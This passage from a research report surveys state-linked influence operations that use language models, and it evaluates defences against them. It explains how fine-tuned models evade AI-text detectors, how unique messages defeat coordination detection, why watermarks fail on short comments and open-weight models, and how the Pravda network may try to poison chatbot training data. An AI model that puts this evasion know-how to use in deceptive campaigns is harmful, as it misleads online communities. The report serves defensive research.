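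The user also had ChatGPT edit reports on many other "cyber special operations", which gave OpenAI something close to a leak. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. They described thousands of accounts, activity on more than 300 foreign platforms, and more than 100 tactics, many meant to harass dissidents. The teams ran AI models, including the Chinese open-weight families DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own machines. They used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, among other things.

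An official writing for superiors has good reason to exaggerate, but OpenAI could match some of the claims to public evidence. For example, one report described a plot to convince people that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead, and Voice of America had reported in 2023 that fake obituaries and photographs of his gravestone were spreading online.

The Takaichi campaign failed by every measure OpenAI could find. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. Its best-known image on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, had 108 views, and its YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. The operators' hashtag, meaning "right-wing symbiont", was in slightly unnatural Japanese. A more idiomatic version, which any good chatbot could probably have suggested from the start, began to appear in November.

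OpenAI has since banned two more groups of accounts that probably originated in China, as it explains in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). One group opposed building American data centres. The other used ChatGPT to produce short comments and cartoons about US tariffs and technology policy, and to help design systems for monitoring social media.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, also mentions DeepSeek, but in connection with a different kind of abuse. A Chinese-speaking group was using ChatGPT to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files, and was looking into automating the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm that the group did so, which shows how little a company may learn once its users move to another model.

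### The GoLaxy files

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of the company's internal documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein and a colleague, Brett Benson, studied the documents, which Vanderbilt later published as an archive. Of all public documents, these come closest to describing a system that profiles individuals and adapts its personas to them.

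GoLaxy calls the system GoPro, short for Smart Propaganda System. It is supposed to follow political debates, identify the people who shape them and quickly produce replies that support the Chinese government's position. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that GoLaxy collected four million posts a day from X and 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese platform WeChat. In an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson write that GoLaxy uses such data to build psychological profiles and tailors its content to each person's beliefs and weaknesses.

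Much less is known about what GoLaxy has done with all this. The table compares the documents' main claims with the evidence the Times could find.

| What the documents claim | What is known |
|---|---|
| GoPro can target people in real time and mount "rapid counterattacks" | It is unclear whether GoLaxy ever used GoPro to write and distribute propaganda automatically |
| GoLaxy has profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and tracks over 2,000 American public figures | The documents do not show how detailed the profiles are, and former US officials saw no evidence of operations in the United States |
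| GoLaxy identified 180,000 Twitter accounts during the dispute over Hong Kong's 2020 security law and spread messages playing down the opposition | The effect is unknown, and GoLaxy denies having done any work on Hong Kong |
| GoLaxy recommended messages for exploiting divisions before Taiwan's 2024 election | Experts disagree about whether the effort worked |
| GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policy | It seems to have made little difference |

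The table hardly supports Goldstein and Benson's description of AI propaganda as "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated". Only one entry clearly involves fake accounts in use, and it describes something Russian troll farms were doing years earlier.

In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) gives a more modest account, placing GoLaxy in a large Chinese industry that monitors public opinion, mostly within China. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices pay such firms to warn them about criticism before it spreads. Many firms also sell software for managing paid or volunteer commenters, mainly to assign tasks and check that people have done them. Fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly at the testing stage.

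The industry's products suit a country where the state can also censor. Abroad, GoLaxy had trouble creating fake personas on platforms such as Facebook and complained of limited funds. Because Western platforms detect coordinated accounts, it had to give up bulk automation and make each account behave more like a real person, which is harder to do at scale. Ohlberg also cites research showing that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns.

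DeepSeek's role is uncertain. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy used DeepSeek's reasoning model to create its personas. DeepSeek released that model in 2025, but most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. Many others are undated, so some may have been written after the release. The Times attributes the information about DeepSeek to GoLaxy's website and links it to the company's public platform, not to GoPro.

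GoLaxy denies building a bot network or tools for psychological profiling, and says it is independent of the Chinese government. Defense One (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation of direct government control, though American officials told the Times they had little doubt that the Communist Party ultimately controls the company. After the Times asked for comment, GoLaxy began removing mentions of its government work from its website. Removing them casts doubt on its claim to independence, but doesn't show that the personas work.

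### Firms for hire and other governments

Marketing claims are sometimes accurate. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that a Chinese operation had used the company's models to write what looked like promotional material, advertising fake social media campaigns and attempts to recruit intelligence sources. OpenAI found that the material matched the operation's online activity, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

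Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 on a commercial service that used a model to decide when its personas should react to other people's posts. This gave the model more control than in most of the cases OpenAI describes, where people chose what to post and where. OpenAI later linked the service to the people behind an operation it had disrupted in 2024, so they had evidently switched providers.

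Some customers and operators come from countries other than Russia and China. According to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, OpenAI's 2024 disclosures included an Iranian group that translated articles attacking the United States and Israel, and an Israeli company, STOIC, that wrote articles and comments supporting Israel in the Gaza war. STOIC also posted criticism of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, during an election. In 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described an AI-assisted campaign aimed at Iran. The US military has also shown interest in using AI for influence work, although interest is weaker evidence than a detected operation.

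The companies' reports are a poor basis for comparing countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and OpenAI describes its investigations as part of an effort to stop "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" from misusing AI. A government outside that category might receive less scrutiny, and it might also have its own models or a contract with a provider. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since catching an operation before it attracts much attention is good publicity. This doesn't make its findings wrong, and the public can check many of them against posts that are still online, but outsiders cannot check which cases it left out.

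### What official assessments conclude

Hybrid CoE is a centre in Helsinki that advises EU and NATO countries on threats short of open war. In a March 2026 paper for the centre, Hanhijärvi concludes that Russian and Chinese operators have so far used AI to add to their older methods, without replacing them. Most of their AI-assisted campaigns have drawn few real readers. The research ended in September 2025, so the paper does not cover the operations OpenAI exposed in 2026, which fit the same pattern.

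Hanhijärvi sees a growing difference between China and Russia. China has strong models of its own, which its operators already use, while Russia lacks the money, chips and specialists to keep up and relies on whatever is on the market. This assessment agrees with OpenAI's evidence that Chinese police teams run DeepSeek and Qwen themselves. Russia's lack of resources is only partly reassuring, because anyone can download those same models.

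The paper draws on a 2025 study of Russian information warfare by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Groups affiliated with the Russian state regard AI as crucial for producing and spreading misleading content in bulk, but their experiments with new tools are often amateurish. Leaked documents also show that Russian operators count attention from Western media as a sign of success. If so, an operation that reaches hardly any readers can still satisfy its sponsors, who then have little reason to pay for better imitation.

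Chinese military researchers have wanted to use AI to manipulate social media since at least 2018, but they worry that foreign models contain Western "biases". This gives them a motive to adapt models, though to the Chinese government's views rather than those of a foreign community.

Some operators may also be trying to influence other people's models. The Pravda network runs more than 200 fake websites and publishes thousands of articles a day that are of little interest to human readers. Its purpose may be to get Russian claims into chatbots' training data, and chatbots have cited its sites. Hanhijärvi cautions that this intention is hard to prove. A citation is also weak evidence that the articles affected a model's training, since a chatbot that searches the web can cite pages it was never trained on.

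### Where the cases fall on the five levels

The table gives the highest level of use that the evidence supports for each case.

| Case | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute | 1 | Users prompted ChatGPT for posts, comments and logos |
| Rybar | 1 | Users prompted ChatGPT for translations and batches of comments |
| "Dr Godsin" and Stop News | 1 | Users prompted ChatGPT and, in places, other companies' models |
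| Chinese police teams | Probably 2 | They ran open-weight models themselves, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone had removed the refusals |
| The service Anthropic described | 3 | A model decided when personas should react |
| GoLaxy | 3, if GoPro works as described | The system is supposed to adapt personas to individual people |

None of these disclosures documents level 4 or 5. GoLaxy comes closest, but it could adapt its personas using only stored profiles and prompts. The published accounts of the files do not mention a model trained on posts from a community in Hong Kong or Taiwan, or retrained on the reactions of people there.

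According to Ohlberg, some Chinese firms in this industry use DeepSeek's R1 as it is, while others base their own models on it. Building such a model could involve fine-tuning, but Ohlberg does not say what text the firms use. They might train a model to sort complaints for a city government, which is most of their business, or to write like Taiwanese voters. According to Hanhijärvi, Google reported in January 2025 that Russian-linked users had looked for information on building an AI chatbot. That is an even weaker hint of fine-tuning, because many people who want a chatbot never train a model.

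The lack of evidence is more informative about models tuned through a provider than about models tuned privately. A provider that offers fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for the model in the Zurich experiment, could inspect the text that customers upload, so an operator would risk being noticed. Nobody can inspect that text in the same way when an operator tunes Qwen on a private server. OpenAI learned about the Chinese teams' local models only because one official asked for help wording a report.

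## Tests of detection and provenance methods

Defenders usually have only the posts and the accounts that published them, which they check for signs of machine writing, familiar propaganda or coordination. They rarely get evidence as direct as the Chinese official's request to ChatGPT. Community tuning weakens some of these signs much more than others.

### Detectors of machine-written text

A statistical detector runs a text through a language model and measures how predictable each word is, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. A trained detector instead learns from labelled examples of human and machine text, and usually does better. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors in eight languages, including Russian but not Ukrainian. The best trained detector had an average F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and Binoculars, a well-known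 statistical detector, had 0.68. Both kinds became much less accurate when the researchers deliberately altered the texts.

In the newest tests, detection of AI-written text is close to perfect on long English documents. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave general-purpose models one document at a time and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each caught 97 per cent of entirely AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One co-author works for Pangram's maker, but the comparison does not favour the company's product, since a general-purpose model did about as well.

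The models could often identify the source of a text too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight developers in the test, the models were right at most 35 per cent of the time. Identifying the source this way would help investigators less with an operation like CopyCop, which probably runs an open-weight model on its own server.

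These documents averaged 751 words. The comments that DFRLab and OpenMinds found in occupied Ukraine averaged 120 characters, or roughly 20 words. According to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Pangram works best on complete sentences and texts of more than 100 words.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for informal writing. Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, some of them Reddit posts. But the sample is small. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of human texts would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them.

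### Russian and Ukrainian

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on social media posts in 22 languages, including posts from Telegram. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written post a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best ready-made detector scored 0.90 in English, 0.78 in Russian and 0.75 in Ukrainian. Detectors trained on the same collection reached 0.98 across all languages, so short posts in these languages can be detected if a defender has suitable examples to train on.

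The models that wrote those posts are now old, but newer detectors also miss many machine-written texts in languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 detected 71 per cent of these texts, and an open detector detected 36 per cent. Some tools for fact-checkers rely on Russian training data to cover Ukrainian. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one whose developers trained its detectors on English, Spanish and Russian and used Ukrainian only for testing.

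High scores can also be misleading. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study using 1,882 Russian documents, Kirichenko (2026) had the same model do the same task under differently worded instructions, then scored the results with four measures of how machine-like a text is. The change in wording lowered three of the scores and raised the fourth. A machine had written both texts in every pair, so the scores must have reflected something other than authorship.

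In the same collection, a program given only the source of each text could separate human from machine texts almost perfectly. A detector may therefore do well on such a test by learning to recognise the sources, and then fail on a Telegram channel where both people and machines post.

Translation makes detection harder still. Kirichenko cites a 2024 study of Russian texts in which detection accuracy was 99 per cent on freely generated text but only 62 per cent on machine translations. Several of the operations OpenAI exposed used ChatGPT partly to translate.

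### Detectors against fine-tuned models

In the test closest to this threat, *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had language models write tweets on 11 divisive subjects, including the war in Ukraine. They used ordinary commercial and open-weight models, as well as models they had fine-tuned on real tweets. The table gives the detection accuracy for GPT-4o. Humans wrote half the posts used to test the automatic detectors, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

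| Who or what judged the posts | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A detector trained on that model's own posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The first row is the best case for a defender, because it requires thousands of posts known to come from the operator's private model. Dawkins and colleagues also trained the detector on posts from a near-twin, built from the same base model but tuned on a different amount of the same data. For one small Llama model, that change alone reduced accuracy from 86 to 78 per cent.

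Defenders also cannot prepare a detector for every model in advance. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) tests this approach on about 20 models and concludes that extending it to the roughly 700,000 available would be infeasible, and that total excludes any model an operator keeps private.

These results are discouraging for defenders, but they don't quite measure community tuning, because Dawkins and colleagues tuned their models on random English tweets. A model tuned on one Telegram community might be harder to detect because it learns that community's slang and typing habits, or easier if it repeats its training posts, as Jiang and colleagues' models often did. Pagan and colleagues found that fine-tuning made some models easier to detect and others harder. The detectors in the table also date from 2025 or earlier. A trial of the latest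 detectors on a model tuned on Russian or Ukrainian Telegram posts would be much more informative.

### Why most flagged comments may be human

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the comments it flags if machine-written comments are rare. Suppose a channel has 10,000 comments and 1 per cent of them are machine-written. A detector that catches 90 per cent of machine-written comments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones will flag 90 of the 100 machine-written comments and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged comments, about 15 per cent, are machine-written.

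In general, if *π* is the share of machine-written comments, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flagged comments that are machine-written is

*πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

| Machine-written | Detected | False alarms | Flagged comments that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 3% | 90% | 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1% | 72% | 28% | 2.5% |

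The second row uses roughly the share of comments that the Telegram network wrote in the channels where investigators first looked for it. The third uses the false alarm rate that Desai and colleagues report for long English documents, which shows how much the result depends on that rate. The last row shows how the best detector in the tweet experiment would perform against the fine-tuned GPT-4o if it made mistakes equally often on human and machine posts, with 39 of every 40 accusations being false.

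Judging accounts instead of single comments reduces false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of human-written comments and its errors are independent, a person who writes ten comments would have at least five flagged only about once in 16,000 cases. But the errors usually aren't independent. For example, someone who writes stiffly in a second language may trigger the detector every time.

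Correctly flagging a comment as machine-written doesn't prove deception, because many people use chatbots to translate or tidy up their own opinions. Better detection also carries a risk for genuine members of online communities. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users, from the text alone. In an occupied town, a tool with that ability could expose a resident who criticises the authorities anonymously.

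### Classifiers of narratives and stances

A narrative classifier detects whether a text supports a known propaganda claim, regardless of who wrote it. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) created a test from 2,183 pages that four search engines returned in January 2024. The searches were in nine languages, including Russian and Ukrainian, and covered twenty pro-Kremlin narratives. Trained coders read each page in English translation and judged that 388 (18 per cent) supported the narrative in question.

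The simplest method was a blocklist of known propaganda sites. It found only 35 per cent of the pages that supported the narrative, and most of the pages it flagged did not support it. More than two thirds of the pages the blocklist missed were on mainstream news sites or the sites of governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions were hurting Europe more than Russia.

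Language models that read the pages did better. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had an F1 score of 0.73 when given the pages in their original languages. Smaller models often mistook a page about a narrative for one that endorsed it. Human coders made the same mistake. When two of them disagreed about a page, a third decided in 62 per cent of cases that it did not support the narrative.

Community tuning can be used defensively, to detect pro-Kremlin texts. Rybár (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and Language Models*, trained one adapter for an open-weight model on about 10,000 pro-Kremlin texts in Russian and another on about 9,000 pro-Western texts in English. The idea was that training a model on pro-Kremlin texts would make similar texts more predictable to it, and so easier to detect. On Czech texts, the pro-Kremlin version had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for both the original model and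 the pro-Western version.

The test contained only 60 texts, and Rybár alone labelled them. Across five rounds of 12 texts each, the pro-Kremlin version scored from 0.57 to 0.97. Russian is also much closer to Czech than English is, so the language of the training texts may explain part of the advantage. The paper reports that the pro-Western version modestly improved on the original model. The five-round averages support this (0.66 against 0.59), but the overall scores do not.

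### Why stance does not expose a bot

A classifier that recognised every pro-Kremlin comment still could not identify which ones came from sincere people. Whoever wrote the *taz* commentary may have believed that the sanctions were a mistake. When a model imitates a community well, the stance an account takes is almost no help in judging whether the account is genuine.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes this exact:

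odds of a bot after reading = odds before × *P*(stance | bot) / *P*(stance | member).

In the data that Gerard, Chang and Volkova collected, 66.5 per cent of Russian bloggers' posts about Bucha called the killings staged. If a bot makes that claim at the same rate, a post that makes it does not change the odds that its author is a bot. If the bot's rate is 80 per cent, an investigator who started with a 1 per cent suspicion should raise it only to 1.2 per cent. Community tuning is designed to bring the two rates closer together, which weakens this signal.

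Gerard, Chang and Volkova warn that filters for factual errors can miss a model's learned stance. A comment that urges people to wait for proof, for example, contains nothing to debunk. If a platform removed comments for their stance instead, most of what it removed would be its users' own opinions.

### Signals from accounts and networks

An operation's accounts have to work together, which can expose them even if every comment is convincing. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that individual messages may look natural while the influence shows only in the overall pattern. Investigators found the Telegram network in occupied Ukraine through such a pattern of high volume and repeated text, but an operator with a language model no longer needs to repeat text.

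Researchers rarely know for certain which real accounts are coordinated. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) avoids this problem by adding invented campaigns to a stored copy of real Telegram data, without posting anything. The data came from 195 English- and Russian-language channels that covered the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts in 2025. In each campaign, a prompted language model ran 5 to 20 fake channels that spread fictional claims.

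Their detectors count the matches between each pair of channels, such as identical posts, and adjust for how much the channels publish:

*w* = *c* / √(*n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>),

where *c* is the number of matches and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of original posts. Two channels with 100 posts each and 20 matches get 0.2. Two busy news channels with 2,500 posts each and 100 matches get only 0.04. Without this adjustment, large news channels looked more suspicious than the fake ones, because they all report the same events.

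The table gives the AUC for three common signals.

| Signal | Campaign shows the pattern | Campaign does not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No better than chance |
| Simultaneous posting | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |

Searching for copied text fails when every message is unique, and the other two signals work only if the campaign happens to show them. Comparing posts by meaning worked much better. Software turns each post into a list of numbers so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. This method detected every busy campaign with an AUC of 1.00, including those that mixed Russian and English.

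Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. The AUC was 0.94 for one and 0.87 for another, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. In the harder case, a threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the fake channels also flagged about 17 per cent of the real ones. With ten fake channels among 195 real ones, that means eight fake channels caught and roughly 32 false alarms.

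The detector wrongly flagged 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran and 16 per cent of pro-Russian channels, but 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay reports from the same agencies or echo one another look coordinated. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that similar behaviour can also arise without manipulation.

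Community tuning would probably damage this signal less than it damages text detection, because it changes how a message sounds, but accounts in one campaign still have to push the same claim. The exception would be an operation that only reinforces what a community already tends to say. Its posts would resemble those of real members in meaning as well as style, although they would add support for an existing opinion rather than introduce a new one.

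Antonakaki and Ioannidis also repeated the test in a simulation where language models ran the ordinary channels too, and every detector failed. By the same measure of similarity in meaning, the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones, so the whole network looked like a single campaign. Testing detectors in such simulations can therefore give misleading results. Real channels could also come to look like a single campaign if more of their owners write with the same few models.

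### Watermarks

Watermarks and content credentials try to record where content came from when someone makes it, so that nobody has to guess later.

In a common design for text watermarks, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each word, and the software makes green words slightly more likely. Readers see nothing unusual. Anyone with the key can count the green words and compare the total with the half that chance would produce. For *g* green words out of *T*, the usual measure is

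*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2).

A 200-word text with 130 green words has a *z* of 4.2, which ordinary writing would reach less than once in 50,000 texts. A 20-word comment with the same proportion, 13 green words, has a *z* of 1.3, and about 13 per cent of ordinary 20-word comments would have at least 13 green words. A watermark is therefore weak evidence about one short comment, though an investigator could test many comments from the same account together.

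Community tuning alone does not prevent watermarking, because the software that selects the model's words adds the watermark. If a customer fine-tunes a model on a provider's servers, the provider can still watermark the model's output. But an operator who runs an open-weight model controls that software and has no reason to add a watermark. Outsiders need the key or the provider's help to check a text for a watermark. Wu and colleagues left watermarks out of their comparison because testers usually have no access to the inner workings of commercial models.

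### Content credentials

A content credential is a signed record attached to a file. It describes how a camera or editing program made the file and includes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The camera or program signs the record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the caption is true.

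Credentials could help viewers spot videos that imitate news brands. If the news agency Unian signed all its videos, viewers would have reason to doubt an unsigned one with its logo, such as the clip about a plot to assassinate Fedorov. This works only if platforms preserve the signature and viewers look for it. Credentials also wouldn't help much with footage from the front, which often comes from soldiers' and residents' phones. Distrusting every unsigned video would mean distrusting most witnesses, and a signature that identifies the person filming could endanger them if they live under occupation.

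Signed records suit comments even less, because a plain-text post has no attached file to hold one and readers have no reason to expect one from a neighbour. The law can require AI companies to mark their output, but an unwilling operator can still decline to use either technique.

### Removing a narrative from a model

Another proposed defence is to train a model to stop repeating a propaganda narrative. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tried this with the claims that NATO's expansion forced Russia to attack Ukraine and that the United States is exploiting Taiwan and will abandon it. They used four open-weight models, including Lapa, the Ukrainian model that had leaned towards Russian claims in Kamińska and Klynina's test. They collected each model's answers that endorsed the narrative, then trained the model to make those answers less likely.

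To find out whether this would work only on direct questions, the researchers also asked the models to explain what other people believe and to compare rival explanations.

| Type of question | Fewer endorsements, NATO claim | Fewer endorsements, Taiwan claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74% | 77% |
| About other people's views | 66% | 68% |
| Comparing explanations | 70% | 58% |

Part of the improvement came from unusable answers, which count as non-endorsements. On direct questions about NATO, 14 per cent of the answers were empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. Makovska and Fletcher adjust for this with a score of *s*(1 − *g*)², where *s* is the reduction in endorsements and *g* is the share of unusable answers. For these questions, the score is 0.743 × 0.864², or 0.55.

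Even usable answers could be poor. For example, when asked why NATO expansion had forced Russia into conflict, one model replied, "Russia said they were, but Ukraine wasn't joining, nor planned to." Lapa largely stopped endorsing the NATO claim in English, but it also became far less likely to give the reference answers that the training was meant to preserve.

The figures come from the best saved version of each model, which the researchers chose partly using the same questions. An imperfect automatic classifier did the labelling. Makovska and Fletcher conclude that the training shifted the models' explanations but did not erase the narrative. In rare cases, a model given an abstract story about countries A, B and C still named the real countries and repeated the original claim.

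They also warn that suppressing a narrative can interfere with legitimate discussion. Historians may want to examine NATO's expansion without accepting the Kremlin's conclusion about it. A developer might still use the method to make a public chatbot less likely to endorse such a claim, but this would not affect copies of the model that operators had already downloaded.

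## What platforms, AI providers and laws have stopped

Platforms often announce how many fake accounts they have removed, but rarely how many they missed or how soon the operators came back. Outsiders can partly work out both for the Telegram network in occupied Ukraine and for the Zurich experiment on Reddit.

### Removals on Telegram

Twice in 2024, many of the Telegram network's accounts stopped posting together. Between 8 and 10 April, 208 accounts posted for the last time, and at least 110 new ones appeared at about the same time. On 3 September another 124 stopped, and 159 became active on 5 and 6 September. If Telegram removed the September accounts, it set the operators back by two or three days.

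DFRLab infers the removals from the accounts' sudden silence. Telegram's "deleted" label on many of the network's accounts supports this, but the operators may have retired some accounts themselves. In early April 2024 they were also introducing the separate group that mostly praised Russian rule, so part of that month's turnover could have been a reorganisation. The two waves involved only 332 of the 3,634 accounts, or 9 per cent.

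Telegram seems to react mainly to volume. The account that posted 1,391 comments on 11 May 2024 never posted again, but by then it had been active for fourteen hours. Accounts that posted less tended to survive longer. This makes a community-tuned model hard to catch, because an account that passes as a regular member doesn't need to post hundreds of times a day.

After an account is removed from Telegram, its comments stay up under the label "deleted" unless the channel's administrator takes them down. By May 2025, four of the five suspicious accounts under the Enerhodar post were gone, but a resident reading the discussion could still have seen the same false majority.

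### Reddit and the Zurich accounts

The Reddit case is easier to judge because the researchers disclosed a list of 34 accounts. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* reports that Reddit removed 21 of them, or 62 per cent. It notes that there is some confusion about the order of events and no explanation of why the other 13 were not removed. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, ended with a list of accounts that were still active. Reddit then banned those too.

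Reddit has not said publicly how it detected the 21 accounts. Its chief legal officer said only that the company had detected "many of these fake accounts", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. 404 Media reports that Reddit also said it had not known about the experiment until afterwards, so it apparently removed the accounts without realising that they all belonged to one research project. Reddit may have noticed something technical, such as a shared connection, but this is a guess.

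The published figures don't separate the accounts by experimental condition, so the 62 per cent is not a detection rate for AI text, let alone for tuned text. It also doesn't show how long the accounts were active before Reddit removed them. If Reddit removed an account in its third month, most of the people it was trying to persuade had already read its comments.

Comment volume would have been a poor clue here, because the 1,783 comments average about 52 per account over roughly four months, or fewer than one every two days.

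### Blocking sanctioned channels

The EU has banned 27 Kremlin-backed outlets from broadcasting to its members. In late December 2024, Telegram began blocking these outlets' channels for users in the EU. Science Feedback's *Telegram takes unprecedented step in blocking Russian media channels* notes that this came two weeks after a critical report, co-written by Science Feedback, on how such outlets used Telegram.

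The most detailed test of the blocks is CEDEM's *A Digital Resilience Gap* (2025). CEDEM, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation, tried to open the outlets' official channels from Poland in July 2025, using ordinary local internet providers. Iryna Subota summarised the results for EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation:

| Outcome | Outlets |
|---|---|
| At least one channel blocked | 16 |
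| All channels open | 9 |
| No channel found | 2 |

The first row overstates Telegram's blocking, because an outlet counts as blocked even if only one of its channels is blocked and several are open. CEDEM also found duplicate channels and showed that users could read a blocked channel's posts if someone had forwarded them to an open one. Russian embassies' channels spread the same material and are harder to block because of the embassies' diplomatic status.

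CEDEM tested access and did not measure audiences, so the outlets could have lost many readers to the blocks or hardly any. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that material from sanctioned outlets was still reaching the EU through the Pravda network in April 2026. Internet providers also failed to block the outlets' websites in 76 per cent of tests in six countries, RBC-Ukraine reported. EU governments are supposed to make providers block these sites, as ISD, a research institute, explains.

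This kind of blocking depends on a list of named outlets, so it can't stop an account that poses as a resident of Melitopol. Community tuning would be useful for that kind of account.

Telegram may also lose its importance in occupied Ukraine. ISW judged in July 2026 that the Kremlin was preparing to block it completely. On 29 July the FSB had put Telegram's head, Pavel Durov, on an international wanted list, accusing him of aiding terrorism by refusing to remove channels that Ukraine's security services supposedly used. According to Subota, some of Sputnik's regional channels have already encouraged readers to move to Max, a Russian messenger. If residents have to move there too, Telegram's record of removing accounts will matter much less to them.

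### The objection to removing opinions

According to CEDEM, Telegram gives three reasons for not removing false content: ideas that seem absurd today may be widely accepted later, a platform shouldn't decide what its users believe, and removing a conspiracy theory can strengthen people's belief in it.

The third reason is a psychological claim that may be true of some theories but not others. The second reason is harder to answer when a platform removes posts for their stance, because that would also delete sincere opinions, such as a resident's approval of a repaired road. The FSB's case against Durov also shows how easily a government can call its enemies' channels a security threat and demand their removal.

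CEDEM replies that the 27 outlets are a separate matter, because the EU bans them as instruments of a state at war and Telegram doesn't have to judge whether each article is true. The ban still restricts what Europeans can read, so it needs its own justification. Removing accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour raises less of a free-speech problem, because the operator loses a false identity and a real resident can still express the same view.

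Durov uses the free-speech argument in other disputes too. In November 2026 he said a Spanish regulator was investigating whether Telegram had broken data protection law by sending users a warning about Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. Durov replied that the law protects privacy, "Not politicians from criticism", as quoted in Meduza's *Durov says Spain is investigating Telegram over an alleged breach* (2026). That case concerns personal data and would not require Telegram to act against fake accounts.

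### The Digital Services Act

The EU's main law on platforms, the Digital Services Act, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public security. The table shows the status of several services on the European Commission's list of 6 November 2026, with user numbers reported by the companies.

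| Service | Monthly EU users | Date of designation |
|---|---|---|
| X | 115.1 million | April 2023 |
| TikTok | 135.9 million | April 2023 |
| WhatsApp | 51.7 million | January 2026 |
| Reddit | 57.2 million | August 2026 |
| ChatGPT, as a search engine | 159.1 million | August 2026 |
| Telegram | "Significantly" below 45 million | Not designated |

Reddit and ChatGPT have until January 2027 to meet the additional duties under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Nothing either company has done so far can therefore be attributed to those duties.

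Telegram must still obey the law's general rules. The Belgian regulator supervises it because its legal representative is in Belgium, according to the Commission's answer to the European Parliament. The regulator told Euronews (2025), which CEDEM cites, that Telegram was unlikely to have passed the threshold. It sees its job as checking procedures, such as whether users can report illegal content, and leaves moderation to the platform.

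Outsiders can't check whether Telegram meets the threshold because it doesn't publish an exact number of users, although the law requires an updated figure every six months. The Commission's research centre began looking into this in August 2024. Telegram's total audience may also be the wrong number. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) explains that WhatsApp qualified through Channels, its feature for broadcasting to a wide audience. By the same logic, people who use Telegram only for private messages might not count.

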